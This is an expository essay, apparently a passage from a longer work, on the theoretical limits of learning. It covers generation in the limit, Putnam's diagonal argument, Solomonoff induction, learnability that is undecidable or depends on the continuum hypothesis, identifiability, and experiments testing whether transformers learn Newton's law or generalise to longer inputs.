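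Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, calculate how many examples may be needed. For three regular languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a ten-state machine, their general bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples, or about 10³⁰¹. They prove that for some families the number needed grows doubly exponentially with the number of languages. For two languages defined by context-free grammars, a richer kind of rule that can describe nested brackets, no program can calculate a sufficient number.

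These are worst cases, in which the examples come from the most confusing part of the target. Random samples make the task easier. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that the chance of error of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm falls exponentially on i.i.d. samples if the algorithm can check whether one set lies inside another. But like the exponential rates in the last section, this result can't be used to work out how many examples to collect. The bounds are also milder when they count mistakes instead of examples. For finite classes, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold proved bounds on the number of mistakes that grow only logarithmically, as *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) reports.

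### Real language models

Some linguists took Gold's theorem as support for the view that children must be born with knowledge of grammar, because the sentences they hear could not be enough to learn it from. Large language models cast doubt on that reading, since they learn mainly from examples of text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem suggests why the reading is wrong, since producing good sentences does not require identifying the grammar behind them. This point applies to real models because it concerns what the task requires, regardless of the algorithm.

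The guarantee of eventual success cannot explain why a language model trained on a particular body of text works well, because it holds only after an unknown and possibly enormous number of examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say the main limitation of their theoretical model is that it assumes the worst case and leaves out the statistical regularities that real language models use. They argue that this also makes their result more general, because it shows that generation is possible without those regularities.

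The theorem on generation in the limit applies equally to every countable class of languages, whether the strings are programs or poems, so it also cannot explain why models do better at some tasks than at others. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) uses generation in the limit to help explain why language models have made such steady progress at programming. The more plausible part of Zhao's explanation is that compilers and type checkers can verify a program at once. Gold's set-up excludes this kind of feedback.

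The least realistic assumption is that the true language is on the list and the data contain nothing else. A generator designed for "all but one" sets, which names one more than the largest number seen, is wrong every time if the target is the set of even numbers. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju prove that if the data can come from any distribution, then for every generator there is a distribution on which it fails at least 99 percent of the time, at infinitely many sample sizes. Identifying the best-fitting set on the list does not solve the problem, because that set may contain infinitely many strings outside the target.

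They also find that a weaker assumption is enough for a finite list. The chance of error still falls exponentially if every member of at least one listed set can occur in the data. However, their definition counts any string that can occur in the data as correct. If the training text contains false statements, a generator that produces similar ones can meet this standard perfectly.

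## What no algorithm can learn, and what no proof can settle

Many of the learners in the last section work through a numbered list of possible targets. Such a list can exist even if no program can write it out, and this limits what a machine can learn from unlimited, error-free data.

Suppose a machine reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, predicting each bit before it appears, and that the sequence is computable, meaning that some program can work out any bit of it. Every program is a finite text, so the computable sequences can be put in a numbered list. As Belot explains in *Mechanical Turkeys*, a learner not bound by the limits of computation could predict each bit using the first sequence on the list that fits the bits so far. This strategy, called learning by enumeration, makes only finitely many mistakes.

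A real learner has to be a program itself. Some programs on the list run forever without producing the next bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. The learner may therefore wait forever if it lets each program finish, but if it skips slow programs, it may miss the right one.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no cleverer method can avoid this difficulty. He was criticising Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be a search for a universal formal method of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a short version of the proof.

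For any program that reads the bits so far and always returns a probability for the next one, we can build a computable sequence that the program never learns. At each step, we run this predictor and add a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to one. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the predictor at each step. The predictor never learns the sequence because it never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

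For example, after w ones in n bits, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (w + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. If we choose 1 whenever 0 and 1 are equally probable, the construction begins as follows.

| Position | Predicted probability of 1 | Bit we choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, a pattern that most people would spot at once. A programmer could improve the predictor by applying Laplace's rule separately to the bits that follow a 1 and the bits that follow a 0. The new predictor soon learns the alternating sequence, but the same construction then produces 110 followed by 1100 repeated forever, which the new predictor never learns. However the programmer improves the predictor, the construction produces another sequence that it fails to learn.

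The bad target in the no-free-lunch theorems was a random assignment of labels, but here it follows a definite rule, and another program predicts it perfectly. With the logarithmic penalty, now in base 2, a prediction of one half incurs a penalty of 1. The predictor's total penalty after n bits is therefore at least n, while the program that generates the sequence has a penalty of zero.

A machine can still learn many smaller classes. For example, programs that use only loops with a limit fixed in advance always halt. Another program can therefore list all the sequences they generate, and a machine can learn those sequences by enumeration. According to a 1972 theorem by Jānis Bārzdiņš, which Belot reports, a predictor that always answers can learn every sequence in a class only if the class is part of one that a program can list.

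Extra information also helps. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) shows that all computable functions become learnable if the learner can observe the computation as well as its results. Suppose, for example, that each bit arrives with the number of steps the target program took to produce it. The learner can then reject any program that takes longer, so it never waits forever for one to finish.

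### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed several universal methods of prediction, one of which combines all computable probability measures. A measure μ gives every finite sequence x a probability μ(x), with μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). It is computable if a program can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy. The measure for a fair coin gives 2⁻ⁿ to every sequence of n bits. A computable sequence has its own measure, which gives probability 1 to every opening segment of that sequence.

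There are countably many computable measures, so we can number them μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … and give each a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to one. The mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x),

and its predicted probability that bit b comes next is ξ(xb)/ξ(x). In effect, each new bit multiplies a measure's weight by the probability that the measure gave to that bit, so measures that predict badly lose influence.

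The sum contains the term w(i)μᵢ(x), so ξ(x) is at least that large. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

The left-hand side is the mixture's total penalty on x. The mixture's regret, meaning its total penalty minus that of μᵢ, is therefore at most −log₂ w(i) on any sequence of any length. If the measure for the alternating sequence has weight 1/1,024, the bound is 10. Since that measure has no penalty on the alternating sequence, the mixture can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less no more than ten times.

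The same bound explains why the mixture converges. Suppose the bits are random and μᵢ gives their true probabilities. The mixture's average extra penalty at each step is then a Kullback-Leibler divergence. In natural logarithms, the expected total of these divergences is at most −ln w(i), or 6.93 for a weight of 1/1,024. Because the divergences are never negative, their total can be finite only if they shrink to zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. For the same weight, the expected number of predictions with a divergence at least as large as that of predicting 40 percent when the true chance is 50 percent is at most about 340.

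Putnam's argument proves that no program can calculate these predictions. If one could, there would be a computable sequence on which the mixture's penalty grew by at least 1 with every bit. But the mixture gives that sequence's own measure some positive weight, so the total penalty on the sequence must stay below a fixed number.

Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which the mixture can be called universal. The first is that it converges to the true probabilities if a computable measure generates the data. This assumes that nature is computable, which is hard to assess. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature did not share statisticians' computational limits. The second is the regret bound, which needs no such assumption. On every sequence, the mixture does nearly as well as any given computable predictor. This is close to what Reichenbach wanted from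 induction, a method that succeeds whenever any method can, but the mixture is not a method that anyone can use.

### The Solomonoff-Levin version

A standard move in computability theory, allowing functions that sometimes give no answer, suggests a way out. No program can list all the computable functions that always give an answer and no others. If f₁, f₂, f₃, … were such a list, the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would be computable but would differ from every function on it. A program can list all computable functions if it includes those that sometimes give no answer. If g is number k on that list, g(k) would have to equal g(k) + 1, which only means that g gives no answer for k.

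Leonid Levin gave the corresponding version of Solomonoff's method a rigorous form around 1970. In this version, a program reads an endless series of coin tosses and writes out bits, and ν(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. Since the program may stop writing after x, ν(x0) + ν(x1) can be less than ν(x), in which case ν is only a "semi-measure". A computer can approximate ν(x) from below by trying more and more series of tosses for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of those that have produced x so far. The total never falls, but we may not know how far it still has to rise. A program can list all these semi-measures, and their mixture is also one of them, so the class has a universal member, unlike the class of computable measures.

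In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg argues that the escape fails. The prediction for the next bit is a ratio, ν(x1)/ν(x), and when both numbers rise the ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg gives a simple proof in a 2026 chapter that no program can approximate the predictions from below. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence that defeats the predictor. We write 1s until the program finds that the predicted probability of another 1 is above one half, which must happen because the predictor converges on 1111…. Then we write a 0, and repeat. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each in a place where the predictor favoured 1. But the predictor is supposed to converge on every computable sequence, so no such program exists.

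A program can still produce a series of approximations that eventually settles on each prediction, but a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone who uses the predictor has to stop at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, no machine can carry out the method. Counting every predictor that is the limit of such a series as a possible method does not help, because Putnam's argument applies again at that level and at every level above it.

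### The mixture as an ideal

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach accept that it is incomputable. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, and Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for induction systems. On this view, real predictors can come closer to the ideal as they get more computing time, even if none reaches it.

Defenders also see the theory as a foundation for Ockham's razor. Coin tosses produce a particular 10-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰ and a particular 1,000-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so sequences with short programs get more weight. The choice of programming language seems not to matter much, because a program written in one language can run in another with the addition of a fixed-length interpreter. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues compared the theory with deep learning, after finding that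 neural networks with randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions.

Sterkenburg replies that the fixed difference between languages can be any size. If a pattern takes ten bits to describe in one language and a million in another, the regret bounds are roughly ten and a million. Any computable predictor is also an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of language and time limit, so the advice to approximate the ideal does not rule out any method. The convergence proof does not depend on Ockham's razor either, because it requires only that every measure has positive weight, whether or not simpler ones have more.

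These replies convincingly rebut the idea that engineers can use the theory to choose which predictor to build, but the regret bound is still useful for smaller mixtures. A programmer who combines 1,024 computable predictors with equal weights gets a computable predictor whose total penalty never exceeds that of the best of them by more than 10. This guarantee is relative to a model, like those that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend. Belot shows that a computable Bayesian can learn any class of sequences that some computable predictor can learn, but adds that the more powerful of these Bayesians do not generally become highly confident in their predictions.

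### Harrington's learner

A single learner can work for every computable function if it does not have to get the next value right. Leo Harrington found such a learner, and John Case and Carl Smith published the result in 1983. The learner receives the function's values in order and outputs a program after each one. From some point on, every program it outputs is correct on all but finitely many inputs.

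Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014) describe the construction in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*. After n values, the learner outputs the following program without running it: "Given input m, spend m steps looking for the lowest-numbered program that reproduces the n values. If you find one, run it on m. Otherwise, answer 0."

Let e be the lowest-numbered program that computes the target. Each program before e gives a wrong answer, or none, on at least one input. Once the learner has seen the target's values on all those inputs, none of the earlier programs can reproduce the data. If m is large enough, m steps are enough to confirm that e reproduces the data, so the output program runs e and gives the correct answer.

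Suppose the search takes 1,000 steps for each value seen. After 100 values, the output program is correct on every input from 100,000 upwards, but it may be wrong on smaller ones, including the next input. After 200 values, it is correct from 200,000 upwards. Each program is wrong on only finitely many inputs, but the next input can always be one of them. Checking n values takes at least n steps, so the program has almost no time to find e on the next input.

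This is why Harrington's theorem does not contradict Putnam's. If each output program always gave an answer on the next input, running the programs in turn would be a computable way to predict a sequence. Putnam's construction would then produce a computable sequence on which every prediction was wrong. Each program could still be correct on all but finitely many inputs, because the inputs it gets wrong can differ from one program to the next.

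The construction can even give wrong answers for inputs in the sample, though the learner could prevent this by storing the sample in the program. *Combining Models of Approximation with Partial Learning* (Gao, Stephan and Zilles, 2015) constructs a learner that keeps Harrington's guarantee and is also eventually right about each individual input. It outputs one exactly correct program infinitely often and every other program only finitely often, but it does not indicate which program is the correct one.

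Case, Chen and Jain showed that for any such learner and any number k, there are computable functions for which the learner gets the next k values all wrong infinitely often. But they also found a learner that works for every computable function and whose failures of this kind become vanishingly rare.

Belot gives a simple proof of a similar 1975 result by Kārlis Podnieks, about predictors that may sometimes run forever without answering. After n bits, the predictor runs roughly the first log₂ n programs side by side until one reproduces all n bits and outputs one more, which becomes the prediction. If program 20 generates the sequence, the predictor always answers after about a million bits. A program that makes a wrong prediction no longer fits the data, so the predictor makes at most about 40 wrong predictions in the first trillion bits.

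Putnam's construction fails against this predictor because a program that builds the sequence may wait forever for a prediction. But a modified construction can search for a way to continue the sequence that leads the predictor to give a prediction, add a term that differs from that prediction, and repeat. So no computable predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on every computable sequence, but one that is allowed to give no prediction can have an error rate that tends to zero on all of them.

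Biased coins show the same contrast between exact learning and approximation. A rule that worked through a list of fractions could find the exact proportion of white balls in Peirce's urn. A similar rule exists for coins whose chance of heads a program can calculate to any accuracy, because those chances also form a countable set. But Bienvenu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find the exact chance for all such coins. The observed proportion of heads still converges to the true chance for every coin.

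### A learning problem that depends on the continuum hypothesis

In 2019 Shai Ben-David and four co-authors described a learning problem that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle. It is a type of problem called "estimating the maximum", which Reyzin's *Unprovability comes to machine learning* illustrates with the task of aiming a website's advertisements at its most frequent visitors without knowing in advance who will visit. The learner sees an i.i.d. sample of visitors and must choose, from a given class of sets, one whose probability is close to the highest possible.

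In the case the axioms leave open, the "visitors" are real numbers between 0 and 1, and only finitely many can appear. The learner must name a finite set that accounts for at least two-thirds of visits, and succeed with a probability of at least two-thirds, using a sample whose size is fixed in advance. Naming the numbers in the sample is not enough, because visits might be spread equally over a million numbers.

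If the visitors are whole numbers, the learner can name every number up to the largest in its sample. This set covers less than a share 1 − ε of visits only if all n examples fall within the longest run of numbers, starting from the smallest, that accounts for less than that share. The probability of that is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Three examples are therefore enough for the two-thirds standard, because (2/3)³ is less than 1/3.

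The method fails for real numbers because infinitely many of them lie below any positive one. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, the real numbers can be arranged in an order, different from their usual one, in which only countably many come before any given number. The learner finds the example x that comes last in this order. It then numbers everything before x as 1, 2, 3, … and finds y, the one with the highest number among the other examples. Its guess is the finite set that contains x, y and everything numbered below y.

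This set contains the whole sample but depends on only two examples. With 20 examples, 380 ordered pairs could determine the set. If a pair determines a set that covers less than two-thirds of visits, the other 18 examples all fall inside it with probability below (2/3)¹⁸. Since 380 × (2/3)¹⁸ is about 0.26, the learner fails less than a third of the time, so 20 examples are enough.

Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms can neither refute nor prove the continuum hypothesis. The axioms also allow infinitely many sizes of set between the whole numbers and the real numbers, in which case no learning rule solves the problem. So nobody can prove or disprove from these axioms that the problem is learnable. Reyzin warns that the result may not matter in practice, because nobody yet knows whether this model of learning helps develop real algorithms.

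Bang and Cho (2026), in *Physics-Aware Learnability*, trace the difficulty to the assumption that a learner can observe real numbers with infinite precision. A physical instrument sorts its readings into at most countably many bins. A learner that sees only the bins can number them and use the method for whole numbers, so the problem becomes provably learnable.

This solution changes what the learner may guess, because a bin can contain infinitely many real numbers. If there are finitely many bins, the learner can name all of them and succeed without any data. Bang and Cho argue that the 2019 theorem applies to an idealisation that no physical device can reach, though they do not claim to refute it. Their argument is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a limit on real machines.

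Ben-David and his co-authors also concluded that no quantity like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in general. Lechner and Ben-David (2024), in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes*, reach a similar conclusion for learning probability distributions, without using the continuum hypothesis. If a whole-number dimension determined how many examples were enough, each of its values would need one function g(k) that gave a sufficient sample size at every level of accuracy k. But for any list of such functions g₁, g₂, g₃, …, the function 1 + max(g₁(k), …, g_k(k)) eventually exceeds all of them, and some learnable class needs a sample size that grows at least that fast. Their result still allows a separate measure of complexity for each level of accuracy.

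### Classes that hide a halting problem

Ben-David and his co-authors instead attributed the trouble to defining learnability by the existence of a learning function rather than a learning algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues therefore developed a version of PAC learning in which the learner must be a program. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, discusses one of their examples. For each i, the function hᵢ labels the number 2i positive. It also labels 2i + 1 positive if program i halts when given its own number, and it labels everything else negative. The class of these functions has VC dimension 1, so it is PAC learnable in the ordinary sense.

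No program can learn this class while guessing only functions in it. If one could, then given enough copies of the single example "2i is positive", it would have to return hᵢ, the only function in the class that labels 2i positive. The label hᵢ gives to 2i + 1 would then show whether program i halts, which no program can determine in every case. A program can learn this class if it may also guess functions outside it, but Sterkenburg proves that there is another PAC-learnable class that no program can learn, even with that freedom.

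Requiring the learner to be a program does not make learnability decidable either. For each program, Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, constructs a class of functions that is PAC learnable if and only if the program halts. One such class contains every function that labels only finitely many whole numbers positive, and labels n positive only if the program is still running after n steps. If the program halts, only finitely many numbers can be positive, so the class is finite and therefore learnable. If it never halts, the class shatters sets of every finite size, so it is not learnable. A general test for learnability would therefore solve the halting problem.

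Caro's second construction uses a formal system of axioms to define a class of functions. Each function can be positive only on numbers that encode a pair of contradictory theorems of the system. If the system is consistent, there are no such pairs, and the class contains only the function that labels everything negative. If it is inconsistent, every statement is a theorem, so there are infinitely many contradictory pairs and the class is not learnable. Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so such a system cannot prove that this class is learnable, even though a machine that always answers "negative" would be right every time without seeing any data.

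Sterkenburg gives a more general argument from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. For any definition of learnability that some computable classes meet and others do not, no program can decide which classes meet it. If the standard axioms prove nothing false about arithmetic, there must also be infinitely many classes whose learnability they leave open. Otherwise, a program could settle every case by searching through all proofs.

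These results hold even with finite precision, because the inputs in Caro's classes are already whole numbers. They do depend on having infinitely many inputs. With finitely many, every class is learnable, and a program can calculate its VC dimension by checking every set of inputs. The practical question is then how many examples learning takes. That question also matters for Caro's classes. If a program halts after a billion steps, its class is learnable, but the VC dimension is about a billion, so no learner can guarantee low error for every target and distribution from a million examples.

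## When the data fit more than one function

Some targets are out of reach even with unlimited data and unlimited computing power, because a different function would have produced exactly the same data. Statisticians call a target identifiable when this cannot happen. Let P_f be the probability distribution of everything the learner can observe if f is the target. The functions in a class are identifiable if, for any two of them,

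P_f = P_g only when f = g.

Identifiability is necessary for learning the whole target, but not sufficient. A coin's chance of heads is identifiable, because coins with different chances have different long-run frequencies, yet no rule can find the exact chance for every coin. Zhao puts problems without identifiability at the bottom of a five-level scale of feedback, where neither more data nor a larger model can help. One of Zhao's examples, the halting problem, does not really belong there. Anyone who runs a program that halts after a billion steps will eventually see it halt, which distinguishes it from a program that runs forever.

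### Missing inputs, hidden variables and changing targets

Data can fail to identify a target because some inputs never occur. Suppose the four-feature spam filter never receives an email with its subject line in capitals. Eight of the sixteen possible messages are then missing, and 2⁸ = 256 filters agree with the target on every email that arrives. All 256 have zero error, so choosing the wrong one causes mistakes only if emails with subject lines in capitals start to arrive.

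Hidden variables can have the same effect. Suppose half of all patients take a new drug, and 70 percent of them recover, compared with 50 percent of the others. Perhaps the drug raises everyone's chance of recovery from 50 to 70 percent. Or perhaps it does nothing, and the difference comes from how ill the patients were, which the records omit. Say half the patients are mildly ill and recover 80 percent of the time, while the other half are severely ill and recover 40 percent of the time. If doctors give the drug to three-quarters of the mild cases and a quarter of the severe ones, the recovery rate is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 percent with the drug and 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 percent without it. Collecting more records of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. A trial that assigns the drug at random could, because a useless drug would leave both groups with a recovery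 rate of 60 percent. Without a trial, the records can still be used to predict recovery as accurately as is possible from knowing who took the drug, but not to work out what the drug does.

A target can also change before the learner has seen enough of it. Suppose someone tosses a new coin each day and then throws it away. If every coin is fair, each has a one-half chance of landing heads, and the record is a random sequence of heads and tails. If instead half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, and the person picks among them at random, each coin's chance of landing heads is either one or zero, but the record has the same distribution.

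### Two chances in one record

Kim and Kang use a changing target to argue that convergence is not the same as learning. In their example, an event has one chance in half of the periods and another in the rest. If the event is rain and the chances are 0.2 and 0.8, the share of rainy days converges to 0.5, but the chance of rain is not 0.5 on any day. A machine could recover the 0.2 by counting rain only on the days with that chance. Kim and Kang object that it would first have to learn which days those are, which they call circular "no matter what definition of 'learning' is adopted".

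They are right that converging to 0.5 is not learning the chance of rain, but statistical learning theorists would not claim otherwise. These theorists define consistency as convergence to the target, and an average of two targets is a different quantity.

Whether the circularity is real depends on how the days are arranged. Suppose the chance is 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days. A machine then needs only the date to keep separate tallies for odd and even days. By the calculation for Peirce's urn, 738 days of each kind, or about four years in total, are enough to bring each estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 95 percent confidence.

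Nobody has to tell the machine about the alternation either. Two consecutive days have the same weather with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, rather than the 0.5 expected if the chance of rain were always 0.5, so the record shows that the chance changes. A programmer could also combine 1,024 forecasting rules in a mixture like Solomonoff's. If one of the rules forecasts 0.2 and 0.8 on alternate days, the mixture's forecasts will converge to those values.

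Even an irregular pattern can be learnable if each chance lasts for a while. Suppose 16 of the last 20 days were rainy and the chance of rain stayed the same throughout. Each rainy day is four times as probable if that chance was 0.8 as if it was 0.2, and each dry day is four times as probable if it was 0.2. The whole record is therefore 4¹², or about 17 million, times as probable under 0.8 as under 0.2.

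Kim and Kang's conclusion holds if nothing observable separates the two kinds of day. Suppose a fair coin toss each night sets the next day's chance, and nobody sees the result. Every possible record of n days then has probability 2⁻ⁿ, just as it would if the chance were always 0.5. No amount of data can distinguish the two cases, and no forecaster can do better on average than by always forecasting 0.5. Because the coin toss is a hidden variable, the example shows only that machines cannot learn some changing chances.

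Kim and Kang raise the same circularity objection to PAC learning, arguing that a machine cannot satisfy the i.i.d. assumption without first learning that its examples come from a single distribution. But the PAC guarantee requires only that the sample be i.i.d., not that the learner know it. Someone who draws from a well-shaken urn and puts each ball back gets an i.i.d. sample without knowing anything about the proportion of white balls. Users need a reason to believe the assumption before they rely on the guarantee, but how they collected the sample can give them one.

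### The same action from different probabilities

Kim and Kang's other argument is about actions. Many machines choose the action with the highest expected gain, and different probabilities can lead to the same choice if the gains also differ. For example, two machines could both decide to carry an umbrella while assigning different probabilities to rain, if they also assign different gains to staying dry.

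| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of rain | 40% | 20% |
| Cost of rain without an umbrella | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of carrying an umbrella in rain | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of carrying an umbrella on a dry day | 3 | 2.25 |
| Expected cost without an umbrella | 4 | 4 |
| Expected cost with an umbrella | 3 | 3 |

Both machines carry the umbrella, and they agree on the expected cost of each option. There is a general recipe for building such pairs. If ν(x) and μ(x) are two probabilities of outcome x and h(x) = ν(x)/μ(x), then

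Σ f(x) ν(x) = Σ f(x) h(x) μ(x),

so a machine with gains f and probabilities ν acts like a machine with gains fh and probabilities μ. In the table, h is 40/20 = 2 for rain and 60/80 = 0.75 for a dry day. Multiplying A's costs by these numbers gives B's costs.

The argument shows that an observer who does not know a machine's gains cannot work out its probabilities from its choices. Kim and Kang also conclude that machines cannot learn the true probability, as the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defines learning. Under his well-known definition, a program learns if its measured performance at a task improves with experience. Kim and Kang argue that because the two machines behave alike, no performance measure can reveal that one of them has learned the true probability.

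But Mitchell's definition fixes the performance measure in advance. Suppose the true chance of rain is 40 percent and A's costs are the measure. A machine that forecasts 20 percent calculates an average loss of only 2 from leaving the umbrella at home, so it leaves it. It then loses 4 a day on average instead of 3, and would perform better if it learned the true probability. A single decision is a crude test, because every forecast above 30 percent leads to the same choice. The logarithmic penalty is a finer test, because its average is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability. Kim and Kang themselves prove that the equivalence disappears if the machine's target is the probability itself and its gain is the logarithm of the probability it forecast for what happens. The equivalence also limits only what an observer can infer from the machine's actions, not what the machine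 can infer from the weather. If the chance of rain is constant, a long enough weather record will distinguish 40 percent from 20.

### A network trained on orbits

Two methods can also make the same predictions for different reasons. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Both methods predict orbits well, but only Newton's gives the strength of the force or applies to other kinds of motion.

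Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. Their network was a transformer, the type behind large language models, with 109 million adjustable weights. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

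The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet, training it further on a small set of examples. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's law would need few examples. After seeing 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of answers, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a nearest-neighbour rule, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers every time.

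The orbits may explain part of this failure. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so m₁, which the force depends on, is hard to infer from the path. In the larger test, Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search returned m₁/eʳ.

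Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks may instead learn what they need to choose a legal move, which is all their training rewards at each step. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed a legal next move. But when the researchers fine-tuned such networks to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. Even so, training on moves helped with other tasks. A transformer trained this way then learned to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights.

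Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the study was about whether AI has already moved from prediction to understanding the world, not whether it can. The study also included a small test of three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of their force predictions were poor, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and more capable models have since replaced all three.

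### Two replies from 2026

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment, but instead of changing the network's weights, they trained a linear probe, which estimates the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On solar systems outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning and 0.45 for a probe given only the raw positions. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and Internò and colleagues think this narrow sample caused the network to lose information about speed and distance. A formula fitted to the probe's estimates contained the correct 1/r² term, but also an extra term, and the estimates were off by 24.5 percent on average.

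Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues tested a network that predicted the explosion badly. Its average error was 140 percent with a linear probe but 18 percent after fine-tuning, evidently because the network had learned the answers during the test.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the network's design instead. The 2025 network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many of those positions the network received. They then used linear probes to look for forces and the measurements of an ellipse. The table gives the share of variation that the probes explained.

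| Past positions the network could see | Force | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

Networks trained on the same orbits came closer to Newton's method or to Kepler's, depending on how many past positions the researchers let them use. The data could not have determined that number, and the network given more positions predicted orbits better. Liu and colleagues chose two because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two.

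Linear probes are weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. For a short time step Δ, a planet's acceleration is approximately

a(t) ≈ (x(t + Δ) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δ)) / Δ².

This is a weighted sum of the next, present and previous positions. If a network represents all three linearly, a linear probe can also read the acceleration, even if the network found the next position by extending an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues had already warned that probes cannot show which of several readable quantities a network uses. The contrast between the two rows of the table is better evidence, because both networks had to predict the next position.

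These replies undermine the conclusion that transformers cannot learn Newton's law from orbits, but not the narrower 2025 finding that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly and still fail to apply the law to a new task after a little more training.

### From short inputs to long ones

Every training set has a longest example, so when inputs can be any length, two functions can agree on everything up to that length and differ beyond it. Engineers want a network that learned to copy or add on short inputs to do the same on longer ones. They call this length generalisation, and transformers achieve it on some tasks but not others. For example, transformers trained to copy short strings often fail on longer strings that contain repeated parts.

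*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for an idealised learner, in the style of Gold's identification in the limit. For each n, the learner considers transformers that can read up to n symbols and keeps those that match the target on every input of up to n/2 symbols. Among these, it picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score rises with the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalises links between distant positions, because the learner cannot tell from short inputs whether such links do harm.

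The guarantee covers every function that a "limit transformer" can compute. This is a single idealised transformer that works at all lengths and uses information about position only in restricted ways. For such a target, once n is large enough, a learner trained on inputs of up to n/2 symbols always chooses a function that is correct on inputs of up to n symbols. In the proof, a cap on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm differs from the target at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are long enough.

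At any given stage, though, only the preference for low complexity distinguishes the target from other functions that fit the data. Suppose the true function copies strings of up to a million symbols and reverses longer ones. The learner may assume that longer strings are copied too, and it will see no evidence against this until the training inputs exceed a million symbols.

Real training differs from this ideal. A two-letter alphabet has about 2 million billion strings of up to 50 letters, too many for any network to train on them all, and engineers do not minimise this particular score. Huang and colleagues nevertheless found that the theory correctly predicted successes and failures on a range of tasks. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the framework that grew out of this work the most predictive account of length generalisation so far. The framework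 uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, to describe tasks that transformers can extend to longer inputs. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), an extension of C-RASP gives a similar guarantee when the vocabulary grows as well as the length.

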